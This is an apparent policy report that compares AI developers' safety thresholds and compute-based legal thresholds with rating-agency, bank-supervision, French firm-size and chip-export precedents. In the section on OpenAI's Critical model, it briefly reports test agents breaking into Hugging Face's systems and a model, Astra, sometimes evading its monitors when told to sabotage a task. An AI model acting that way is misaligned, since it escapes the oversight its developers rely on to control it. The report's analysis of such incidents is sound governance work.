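| Higher threshold | The model can replace a world-leading specialist, so that a well-funded team could develop a novel weapon with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse | "Critical": the model can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or can make a regulated or novel agent without human intervention |
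| What follows | Anthropic extends protections of at least the same strength to more uses, and advises policymakers on detection and response | OpenAI halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Test | No fixed test; Anthropic assesses the evidence in a risk report every three to six months | Automated tests with indicative scores set in advance, further expert studies if needed, and an overall judgement |
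| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal group; the board can reverse the decision |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's lower thresholds are similar, but a model could reach OpenAI's higher threshold without reaching Anthropic's. If a model connected to laboratory equipment could produce a known, regulated pathogen with no human help, OpenAI would have to rate it Critical and halt development. Anthropic's higher threshold covers novel weapons, so the model might reach only the lower one, for which Anthropic already has protections.

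Neither policy gives a number for "significantly" or "meaningful". If a model raised novices' chance of completing a dangerous procedure from 5% to 15%, the company would have to decide whether that was enough. OpenAI's tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release, and include questions on how to fix problems in the laboratory. The tests leave less room for judgement, but OpenAI must still decide whether the results meet its threshold.

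Both companies compare the help a model gives with a fixed baseline. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, and the baseline for Anthropic's higher threshold is a world with no AI models better than those of 2023. This is a strength because if companies compared each new model with whatever competitors already offered, every model would seem to add little, even as the total danger grew.

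Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the level for biological and similar weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company also runs early warning tests, which are meant to alert it before a model reaches a critical capability level.

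### When a competitor releases a dangerous model

OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

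The last condition prevents a race to the very bottom, but it ties OpenAI's minimum to the behaviour of the least careful company. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts at misuse and a competitor's stop 60%. OpenAI could in principle go down to 61%. The condition about overall risk would probably rule out such a large drop while the competitor had few users. But that condition becomes easier to meet as dangerous help becomes more widely available elsewhere, because OpenAI's own safeguards then make less difference. In the journal example, the loosest standard on offer similarly determined what got published.

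Anthropic took a different approach when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. An earlier version allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model was well short of the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place. The current policy separates Anthropic's own commitments, which hold regardless of what competitors do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. For a model past the higher biological threshold, it recommends security that would probably match RAND's SL4, which is meant to withstand most attacks by leading state hackers, but Anthropic does not promise to reach that level on its own.

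Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. This is reasonable up to a point, but every developer can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, none of them will pause.

Anthropic's policy also becomes stricter in two situations that depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its leading competitors can make such an argument, it promises to delay until it matches them. Both promises cover only "highly capable" models, meaning those that can automate AI research or have dramatically accelerated it. A model that crossed only a biological threshold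 would not trigger them. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve any decision that relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky.

### How Anthropic's thresholds have changed

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023. Some revisions corrected rules that had worked badly. The first version required tests every three months, and Anthropic (2026) reports that it once finished them three days late because its staff wanted to improve them. Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months in October 2024. It also dropped a required safety margin between tested models and the next threshold, because its methods could not predict that margin with confidence.

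The same revision changed the threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own. Reaching it would no longer trigger stronger safeguards automatically, only more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic had concluded that the abilities described in the original threshold did not warrant the stronger safeguards.

The timing of some later changes is more troubling. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, the protections it required for more dangerous models. Those protections no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal the model and that the main danger came from large numbers of outside users. That may well be correct, but a company should be able to reach that conclusion before its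 first ASL-3 model is nearly ready.

Anthropic has moved its threshold for automated AI research further. Under its 2025 policy, stronger duties began when a model could fully automate the work of entry-level researchers. On 10 February 2026, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. A complete rewrite of the policy took effect two weeks later. The current version has no threshold for automating entry-level work. Its threshold is met when a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or when the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation.

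Anthropic's new policy still addresses the underlying concern. It has a separate category for models that could sabotage the company's work, and it requires the company to describe that risk in its regular reports. But the policy dropped the old trigger just as it was becoming hard to show that a model was below it.

Anthropic revised the new threshold in April and again in July. Under the July version, the threshold depends on the overall pace of progress, including any factors that offset the speedup from AI tools. If the tools double the pace and a chip shortage halves it, the overall pace stays the same and the model does not cross the threshold. Anthropic says it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and admits that this has "proven difficult to operationalize".

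Not every revision loosened the policy. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and in April 2026 it gave the trust power to demand outside reviews of its risk reports. In May 2026 it rewrote the threshold for novel biological weapons, which now refers to a well-funded team rather than a state. It is hard to tell whether a model would reach this threshold sooner or later than the 2025 one.

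### OpenAI's first Critical model

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to apply its highest threshold, Critical, to the risk of cyberattacks. As with biology, the rule is to halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In July, agents running one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests had broken into Hugging Face's systems. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in a different model, Astra.

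OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also reports that, after the Hugging Face incident, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient. It released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), 27 days after the first announcement.

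During those weeks, OpenAI kept the April 2025 wording of its capability threshold and put its own model in the most dangerous category. This placed a considerable burden on the company. The new monitoring alone used computing power equal to about 20% of the computing it monitored. This decision is the best evidence that a company will enforce its own threshold against itself.

OpenAI's 2025 framework did not specify what safeguards a Critical model would need. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August, it already suspected that Astra had reached the Critical level but still described the update as future work. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was in progress. OpenAI therefore decided which safeguards were sufficient while preparing the model for release.

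In 2025, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the framework did not state how much assurance its safeguards must provide, and so "isn't much of a commitment". Astra's release supports this objection. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, but the framework gives no figure for judging whether 91.5% is enough. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when researchers instructed it to sabotage a task.

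### Expertise and enforcement

The main defence of self-set thresholds is that companies know more than governments about what their models can do and which safeguards work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, defends California's approach on these grounds. Under this approach, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and public bodies verify it. Legislators who fixed detailed rules now might choose bad ones, whereas published frameworks give them evidence for writing better rules later. Anthropic's abandoned testing schedule supports this argument, since a schedule fixed in statute would have been slower to correct.

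SB 53 makes a company's framework enforceable, but the company decides which document counts as its framework. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework. That document's tiers for biological weapons repeat the High and Critical thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework almost word for word, but only the Preparedness Framework requires development to halt at the highest tier. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it may continue development if the risk is acceptable. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

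So the attorney general could have trouble enforcing the most demanding promises. They still have some legal force, because SB 53 forbids a company from making materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them. A company could be liable for falsely claiming to have halted development, but probably not for openly abandoning its promise to halt.

Outside scrutiny is increasing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that four organisations, including the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research, would independently assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The assessments began more than two months after Astra's release.

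### Whether the thresholds come before the results

The objection to self-set thresholds is that a company can change a threshold when a model approaches it. Scientists face the same temptation with significance levels, so Lakens and colleagues want researchers to justify theirs before collecting data. The AI companies' policies do justify each threshold and explain most of the changes, and their explanations are fuller than those of the few journals that advise a significance level.

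Companies do much less well on timing. A study has one set of results, but a company produces a new model every few months, so any revision comes after one model and before the next. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the standard changed between the start of a model's training and the decision about its release. For Astra, the standard for safeguards changed during that period, though the capability threshold did not. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic changed the security standard in the final days. The research threshold changed between models, but when Anthropic already knew that its latest model was hard to place below the existing threshold. This doesn't prove bad faith, since companies learn most about a threshold when a model gets close to it. But reviewers would rightly reject the same explanation from a researcher who changed her significance level after seeing the data.

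Fixing the wording of a threshold would not be enough, because the companies also judge whether a model has met it. By contrast, a researcher who has committed to a significance level of 0.005 cannot decide that a p-value of 0.03 passes. OpenAI comes closest to such a fixed rule by setting indicative scores for its automated tests in advance, but it makes the final decision on all the evidence. Anthropic declines to specify its tests in advance, saying that they go out of date too quickly. This discretion can also make a company more cautious, as when OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra before it was sure that the model was Critical.

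To follow Lakens and colleagues' advice, a company would judge each model under the policy in force when its training began and, before testing its safeguards, would publish the standard they must meet. If it discovered during training that a rule was mistaken, it could report the result under both the old rule and the new one. SB 53 requires none of this. The European requirement that companies describe a tier they have not yet reached is a partial equivalent, but it covers only the description of the danger. OpenAI had such a description for Astra more than a year in advance but had no standard for the safeguards.

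## What have firms done elsewhere when they could choose a standard or stay under a line?

Most AI laws with compute thresholds are too new to show how developers respond to them. Bond issuers, banks, French manufacturers and chip designers have been subject to numerical standards for longer. Some of them chose a lenient assessor, and others stayed just below the threshold at which their duties began. These choices were possible or profitable because of particular conditions, only some of which hold for AI developers.

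### A third opinion on a bond

A company that borrows by selling bonds pays rating agencies to assess how likely it is to repay. The most important line on their scale separates investment grade from high yield, or "junk". An American life insurer must hold more than three times as much capital against a bond just below that line as against one just above it, and many pension funds' charters restrict them from buying junk bonds.

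Nearly all large American bonds have ratings from Moody's and S&P. If the two disagree, the issuer can pay a smaller agency, Fitch, for a third. Under the usual rule, the lower of two ratings counts, or the middle one of three, so adding a Fitch rating can lift a bond over the line but never push it below. *Tiebreaker* (Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann, 2009) examined how issuers used this option between 2000 and 2008 for bonds that already had both main ratings.

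When Moody's and S&P rated a bond on opposite sides of the investment-grade line, it was about twice as likely as other bonds to get a Fitch rating. If Fitch then rated it investment grade, the issuer's borrowing cost was about 0.41 percentage points lower than if Fitch rated it junk, a difference of about $2 million a year on a $500 million bond. Elsewhere on the scale, a new Fitch rating had no measurable effect on borrowing costs, and Fitch's ratings predicted defaults less well than those of the other two agencies. The rating was valuable because of the legal classification it brought, and it gave investors little new information.

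Bongaerts and colleagues are reluctant to call this shopping. Issuers looking for flattering opinions would have gone to Fitch across the whole rating scale, especially when their prospects were hard to judge, and they did not. There is some sign of shopping at the investment-grade line, though. When the first two agencies disagreed, a Fitch rating improved the bond's official classification about 65% of the time on average, but about 85% of the time when investment grade was at stake. Whether this counts as shopping matters more to financial economists than to a regulator, because either way issuers bought an extra rating mainly where it had legal consequences. They could do so because they were free to add a rating, and under the rule for combining ratings it could not worsen the bond's classification.

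### Rating agencies that matched their rivals

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks pooled loans and mortgage securities into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and sold claims on each pool in layers. The top layer took losses last, and banks wanted it to be as large as possible while still getting the highest rating, AAA. If a bank disliked a rating agency's opinion, it could pay a small fee to break the contract and keep the opinion secret.

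*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) distinguishes shopping, where every agency applies its own standard honestly and the bank publishes only the ratings it likes, from catering, where an agency relaxes its standard to win the business. If only shopping had occurred, a CDO rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P would have passed two honest tests, and should have turned out safer than one with a single rating.

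Investors seem to have reasoned this way. Across 2,790 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007, they demanded about 0.05 percentage points more interest when only one of the two agencies had rated the deal. Yet the single-rated deals turned out to be safer, with roughly a third the odds of a formal default event. But only about 11% of the deals had a single rater, and these may have been unusual in other ways.

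The better evidence comes from 716 CDOs for which Griffin and colleagues obtained both agencies' modelling assumptions. On the same deal, the agencies' estimates of default probability differed by 30% on average, and their assumptions about how far defaults would occur together differed by 57%. Yet in the larger sample they agreed on the AAA rating for 96% of the money. The agencies closed the gap with adjustments made outside their models. When Moody's model supported an AAA layer 10% larger than S&P's did, S&P went about 7% beyond its own model's result. In the reverse case, Moody's went 3.5% beyond its own. An agency might have had good reasons to adjust, such as information its model left out, but deals with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades.

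Banks could choose their rating agency, and that alone would have let them take weak deals to a more lenient one. Because they also paid the agency they chose, the agencies themselves became more lenient. A former Moody's manager told the official inquiry into the financial crisis that he had been able to refuse just one particularly questionable deal, and that the banker then got the AAA ratings with another agency's help. In Lerner and Tirole's model, sceptical users keep certifiers honest by ignoring lenient ones, but CDO investors paid extra for the second rating.

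### Bank examiners who took turns

An American bank can choose a state or a national charter, and the charter determines who supervises it. Because banks can choose, it is hard to tell whether state supervisors are lenient or merely attract a different sort of bank. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by using a rule from the mid-1990s, under which state and federal examiners take turns inspecting healthy state-chartered banks every 12 or 18 months. The bank can't choose which one comes, so if its rating rises and falls as the examiners alternate, the examiner is the likely cause.

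The study used bank inspections from 1996 to 2010, in which examiners rated banks from 1 (best) to 5. Federal and state examiners took turns inspecting banks under the same rules, but federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and state examiners made 55% of the upgrades. The state upgrades partly reversed the federal downgrades. A bank whose federal ratings were one standard deviation harsher than usual, relative to its state ratings, was 40% more likely to end up in serious trouble. States with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures, but leniency wasn't randomly assigned, so this correlation can't show that it caused the failures.

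The main reason for the leniency seems to have been concern for the local economy. A one-standard-deviation rise in local unemployment widened the gap in leniency between state and federal examiners by about half. States that spent less on training their examiners were also more lenient. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that examiners were lenient in the hope of being hired by the banks they examined.

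Because the rotation removes choice, these results measure banks' incentive to shop for a supervisor, not how many did so. The evidence on that is more limited. States with more lenient examiners attracted more new and relocating banks. In 2007, the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its charter and moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision after one of its supervisors increased scrutiny of its property appraisals and the other criticised a type of loan it sold.

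Before the rotation began, both supervisors oversaw each bank all the time. Once the supervisors started taking turns, the banks' ratings improved and the banks reported fewer bad loans, compared with similar banks that had the same supervisor throughout. Agarwal and colleagues read this as weaker supervision, because the tougher examiner now came only half as often. If legislators let compliance with one AI regime count as compliance with another, supervision will probably weaken somewhat in the same way when the regulators differ in strictness, even if the written requirements match.

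### French firms with 49 employees

A French firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee, introduce profit sharing and report on its employment contracts every month. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2012) used the tax records of manufacturing firms to estimate what these duties cost. In those records, far more firms have 49 employees than 50, a pattern that does not appear among American firms.

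The number of firms in a country normally falls with size along a smooth curve called a power law. In France the curve breaks at 50 employees. Unusually many firms have 49 employees and unusually few have between 50 and about 59, after which the curve resumes its old slope at a lower level. Garicano and colleagues infer the cost of the rules that start at 50 mainly from that lower level, because firms above the line hire fewer people than they otherwise would. They estimate that the cost is equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. The economy loses 1.3% of GDP if wages can fall freely to offset it, and 3.4% if they can't fall as far, which is more realistic for France.

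The immediate jump in cost at the fiftieth employee is modest, about a fifth of one worker's yearly wage. But one more employee adds little to the profits of a firm that already has 49, so even a small jump can stop it from hiring another.

Many of the firms that reported 49 employees may have had more. Firms declare their own headcount in the tax records, and a wrong figure brings no tax penalty. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated headcounts from payroll records, which are much harder to falsify because social security contributions depend on them. They used the same definition of headcount as the tax form, and the spike at 49 vanished. The share of firms that declared too few employees jumped from about 50% to 70% at the line. Firms with 50 employees tended to leave out one, firms with 51 left out two,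 and so on, which is hard to explain as innocent error.

The duties also followed the declared headcount. The share of firms with a works council, or at least an attempt to elect one, rose from about 25% to 60% once the declared headcount passed 49. Unions looking for firms without a council usually had no other figure to use.

Garicano and colleagues doubt that misreporting matters much, since the penalties for it are heavy. They also get similar cost estimates from payroll data, where the curve still drops to a lower level. This supports their estimate for larger firms, but Askenazy and colleagues explain the spike itself better. A threshold can therefore lead many firms to report a size just below it without making them smaller.

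### Nvidia's chips for China

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The rule applied to powerful chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. According to Fortune (2023), the government chose this measure because fast connections make chips especially suitable for linking together in data centres and supercomputers. Nvidia had expected $400 million in quarterly sales from China.

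Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the transfer rate cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second (Silicon UK, *Nvidia Offers Slower Chip For China That Meets US Export Controls*). The H800 followed as a substitute for the newer H100. Nvidia said in a statement carried by Euronews (2022) that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could reprogram the chip to exceed the limit.

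The cut didn't change the chips' peak calculating speed, so customers lost little beyond some efficiency in connecting them. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 H800s.

In October 2023, the government dropped the transfer rate from its rules and adopted total processing performance, which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992, above the main threshold of 4,800. The A800 calculates just as fast and gets the same score. The rules also use performance density, which is performance relative to the chip's area, to stop buyers from combining many weaker chips. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) expected the change to catch the A800 and H800, along with Nvidia's L40S and Intel's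 Gaudi2.

Nvidia then designed the H20. It performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which a lower tier of controls began for chips of its density. To stay under the line this time, Nvidia had to give up about 85% of the H100's calculating speed. It also gave the H20 faster memory than the H100. Faster memory helps when running a trained model, and the rules didn't count it. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it also needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and in July Nvidia said it had been assured of getting one.

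The first rule failed because engineers could easily lower the measured number while keeping most of what worried the government. The second rule made that much harder. Nvidia had a strong incentive to try under both rules, because it needed a government licence to sell any chip above the line in a large market.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI developers

AI developers mostly can't choose their regulator. Countrywide could leave its supervisors by changing its charter, but an AI developer answers to every state whose law covers it. Those states may still enforce nearly identical laws differently, as bank examiners did. California might be reluctant to act against the developers based there during a downturn, though that is a guess based on how state bank examiners behaved.

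Illinois's yearly audit is the main exception, because the company will choose and pay its own auditor. An auditor that finds many faults may lose the next contract, and the same pressure distorted the ratings of CDOs. The auditor's independence and the published summary of its findings are useful protections, but Moody's and S&P also worked from published criteria. New York charges large developers for the cost of supervision, which is less worrying because they can't choose a different regulator.

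How much a developer's duties increase at the compute threshold depends on the law and the developer. In Europe, the increase is large when a company's first model crosses 10^25 FLOP. In the American states, where the threshold is 10^26, the increase is small for companies below the $500 million revenue cutoff, while larger companies take on most of the duties with their first frontier model. Companies above the cutoff that have never crossed 10^26 therefore have the most to gain from stopping at 9.5 × 10^25, and there can't be many of them.

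The condition that AI developers meet most fully is having a measure that engineers can adjust. Distillation and longer reasoning can lower a model's training compute while preserving much of its ability, similar to how Nvidia's A800 kept the A100's calculating speed. Developers have less incentive than Nvidia had to stay under the threshold, because a developer above it can still sell its model once it has met its duties.

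### Do AI models bunch below the lines?

If developers were avoiding the thresholds, there should be unusually many models just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP and unusually few just above. Epoch AI's counts neither show this pattern nor rule it out. They don't show where models fall between the two thresholds, and a shortage of models above 10^26 could also be due to the expense of such runs or to developers not disclosing them.

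Even with exact figures, there would be very few models to study, whereas the French studies had tens of thousands of firms. If the fifteen or so models between the lines were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with equally many in each doubling of compute, one or two would fall between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26. Chance alone would put three or more there about 17% of the time, and four or more about 5% of the time.

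The figures are also far from exact. A headcount of 49 can be told apart from one of 50, but if outsiders can estimate a model's compute only to within a factor of two, they could put a true total of 9.5 × 10^25 anywhere from about 4.8 × 10^25 to 1.9 × 10^26. Errors that large would spread a real cluster of models just below a threshold over both sides of it. The missing models add to the problem, because a developer close to a threshold has a particular reason not to publish its total.

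Regulators don't have the necessary data either. The European Commission receives notifications only for models above 10^25 FLOP, and the spike would be below that threshold.

If a spike did appear in developers' own figures, the French experience suggests that the companies might have trained less, or trained as much as before and counted less of it. Finding out which would require records that developers can't easily alter, like the payroll records in France. The nearest equivalents are cloud providers' bills and logs of chip use. These would need to cover models on both sides of the threshold, from before and after the duties began.

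## Should there be one threshold or several, and at what level?

Proposals for an American threshold now differ by a factor of ten, as the European and Californian laws do. Anthropic wants federal duties for large developers to begin at 10^25 operations, while the FRONTIER Act in Congress would keep the states' figure of 10^26. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the compute of the leading models. Others would set separate thresholds for different duties, or decide who has duties by company size or model abilities.

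### One number everywhere

With a single national or international threshold, a company could know before buying chips whether a training run would trigger legal duties, and the answer would be the same in every market. The threshold would give it no reason to train a weaker model for Europe or to stay out of Europe. Governments without their own experts could adopt the same threshold, and regulators could share test results more easily because they would all examine the same models.

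Using one threshold instead of two saves a developer little, because it calculates its total compute only once and can compare that total with a second threshold at hardly any extra cost. The main expense is doing different work under each law. California, New York and Illinois already share both of their thresholds, but a large developer will face two different reporting deadlines and an audit in only one of the states. CSIS also finds that laws differ in who has duties. SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind only developers, while the vetoed SB 1047 would also have bound computing providers and auditors.

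A mistake in a shared threshold also affects every country that uses it. If 10^26 is too high, they will all miss the same models, whereas today the lower European threshold catches some that the American states miss.

### Several lines for different duties

The case for several thresholds is that no single amount of compute suits both a short notification and a yearly audit. Suppose that a notification costs a developer $10,000, an audit costs $2 million, and a low threshold covers 100 developers whose models are harmless. Requiring notifications would waste $1 million, a tolerable price for finding the few dangerous models the threshold also covers, but requiring audits would waste $200 million. Cheaper duties should therefore start at lower thresholds than expensive ones.

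The EU already uses two thresholds, requiring documentation from about 10^23 FLOP and risk assessments from 10^25. A low first threshold would give regulators information they now lack. California has no official record of how many models fall just below 10^26, so its Department of Technology has to recommend whether to move the threshold without knowing how many more models a lower one would cover.

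The drawback of several thresholds is complexity. A small company may need a lawyer to tell it which of four thresholds it has crossed, and legislators may be tempted to add duties to the lowest one because it covers the most developers. But if the duty at the lowest threshold remains no more burdensome than a notification, several thresholds make better use of compute, a crude measure, than one does.

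### A threshold of 10^25 for large developers

Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 operations that applies only to large developers. The lower threshold would cover capable models that take relatively little compute to train, and the size condition would exempt start-ups. Much of the work would not be new to large developers that sell in Europe, which already have to estimate their compute and evaluate their models at that level. The change would matter most for large developers' models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, which need no transparency report under SB 53.

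A strict condition on company size would exempt a start-up that trained an exceptionally capable model with investors' money. SB 53 handles this case better because it gives small frontier developers lighter duties instead of none.

Anthropic turned its proposals into a draft federal bill, which Politico published in October 2026. The company told Bloomberg, whose report was *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), that the bill represents its Advanced AI Framework, which it had already been promoting to federal and state lawmakers. The critics concentrated on what would happen to a model above the threshold. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, sets out the main terms:

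- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.
- Independent evaluators would register with the department and check the models. Developers could pay them, provided that the payment did not depend on the result.
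- The bill would displace some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI objected that evaluators would need no licence, so they would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Banks' freedom to choose their rating agency had much the same effect before 2008. Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, judged the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act on both evaluators and blocking a model. Anthropic replied that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. These objections show that a low threshold achieves little if the duties above it are weak, but they do not weaken the case for 10^25.

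### A higher threshold

Sacks objected on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal safety legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks argues that rules meant for the most advanced systems would also cover developers of much weaker ones, and that well-funded laboratories could absorb the cost more easily than smaller rivals.

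Fixed compliance costs do weigh more heavily on smaller developers. If compliance costs every developer $3 million a year, that is 6% of revenue for one that earns $50 million and 0.03% for one that earns $10 billion. The lower threshold is also getting cheaper to reach. By Heim and Koessler's figures, a 10^25 FLOP training run that cost about $7 million in 2024 costs about half that now.

This is a good argument against a threshold of 10^25 that applies to everyone, as Europe's does. It is much weaker against Anthropic's proposal, which already exempts smaller developers. Raising the threshold to 10^27 would also spare small companies, but it would release the largest companies from duties for every model below that figure. A size condition exempts only small companies, though companies just above the size cutoff would pay the same fixed cost as Google.

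### Rules for companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies by attaching duties to the large businesses that develop the most advanced AI, identified by something like their spending on AI research and development. Many of the dangers depend on how well a company guards its models, what it lets them do internally, and whether its safety staff can stop a project. Those practices apply to all of its models. A company test also needs less revision when training methods change, because a developer that switches from large training runs to distillation or longer reasoning still spends billions.

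A spending threshold would catch a heavily funded laboratory that has not yet sold anything, which a revenue threshold would miss. The FRONTIER Act uses both spending and revenue to define a large developer, but the company must first have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

A Californian bill of December 2026 would cap the share of computing power that leading developers may devote to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. It would also require monthly reports, which independent evaluators would verify. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill's author, state senator Josh Becker, said that it would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest but did not name them. A list of five would be easy to administer, but somebody would first have to decide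 how to measure speed, and the list would leave out the sixth laboratory however dangerous its models were.

The general weakness of company tests is that they miss a small developer with a dangerous model. Such a developer might build on a model that someone else has released, or find a much cheaper training method. Few small companies can reach the frontier alone today, so a company test would cover most of the risk, but it needs a second rule for the exceptions.

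### Definitions that follow ability or the frontier

Legislators use compute and company size as proxies for whether a model can do serious harm. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, August 2026), Michelle Lopes Maldonado argues that the law should define frontier models by their abilities. Two models can have the same abilities but use very different amounts of training compute, so a compute threshold can treat equally dangerous models differently. Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, to consult companies, write a definition based on dangerous abilities, and update it regularly.

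The EU's AI Act already contains part of this idea. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model lacks these capabilities.

Maldonado also wants the category to stay small. She argues that a threshold meant for a handful of models will soon cover hundreds, imposing costs on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. But a definition based on danger can conflict with one based on closeness to the frontier. Suppose that five models can help a novice make a biological weapon this year, and that fifty can do so in two years, when the leading models have moved far ahead. A definition based on danger would cover all fifty, while one based on closeness to the frontier might cover only the best five and exempt the other forty-five, although they would be as dangerous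 as the original five were. Following the frontier makes sense for risks that nobody yet understands, because those appear first in the newest models. For known dangers, the law should use a fixed level of ability, even though the number of models above it will grow.

Under either kind of definition, a developer can't tell before training whether the law will apply, and outsiders would find it hard to check the result. A test of abilities therefore works better as the second step Heim and Koessler recommend, after compute has identified which models to test.

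### How the rules sort the same four models

The table applies five simple rules to four invented models. "Large" means above whatever size cutoff the law uses. The table leaves out capability tests because their results would depend on the model.

| Rule | Large company, 8 × 10^24 | Large company, 4 × 10^25 | Start-up, 4 × 10^25 | Start-up, 2 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25, every developer | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
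| Above 10^26, every developer | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Above 10^27, every developer | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Above 10^25, large developers only | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| All models of large developers | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP might be too weak to need regulation, or it might be a distilled model nearly as capable as its teacher. Only the company rule covers it, and it does so in either case. Whether legislators should accept the extra burden depends on how often models with low compute totals are highly capable.

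### Does compute still pick out the models that matter?

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's models are among the most capable on the market, so his statement suggests that the American threshold excludes many of the models a leading developer sells. It is also consistent with Anthropic's argument for a lower threshold.

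"Most" is consistent with two very different situations. Developers usually release models in several sizes, with smaller ones for low-cost, routine work. If Anthropic released six models and only the strongest exceeded 10^26, that threshold would have identified the right one. If the strongest was also below 10^26, the threshold would miss a model at the frontier. The statement covers only released models, so the company could have larger ones in internal use. It doesn't show that the models were above 10^25 either, and some may have been too small for Anthropic's own proposed threshold. The compute total also depends on what Anthropic counted, such as whether it included synthetic data.

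Sacks's figure of about 10^27 for leading models is plausible for the largest training runs. Grok 3 was the first model to pass 10^26, in February 2025, according to the Center for Data Innovation. If the largest runs have since grown fourfold a year, the long-run rate Heim and Koessler report, they would be about thirteen times larger by December 2026, or roughly 1.3 × 10^27. Sacks and McCandlish can both be right if the largest models use ten times as much compute as most of Anthropic's.

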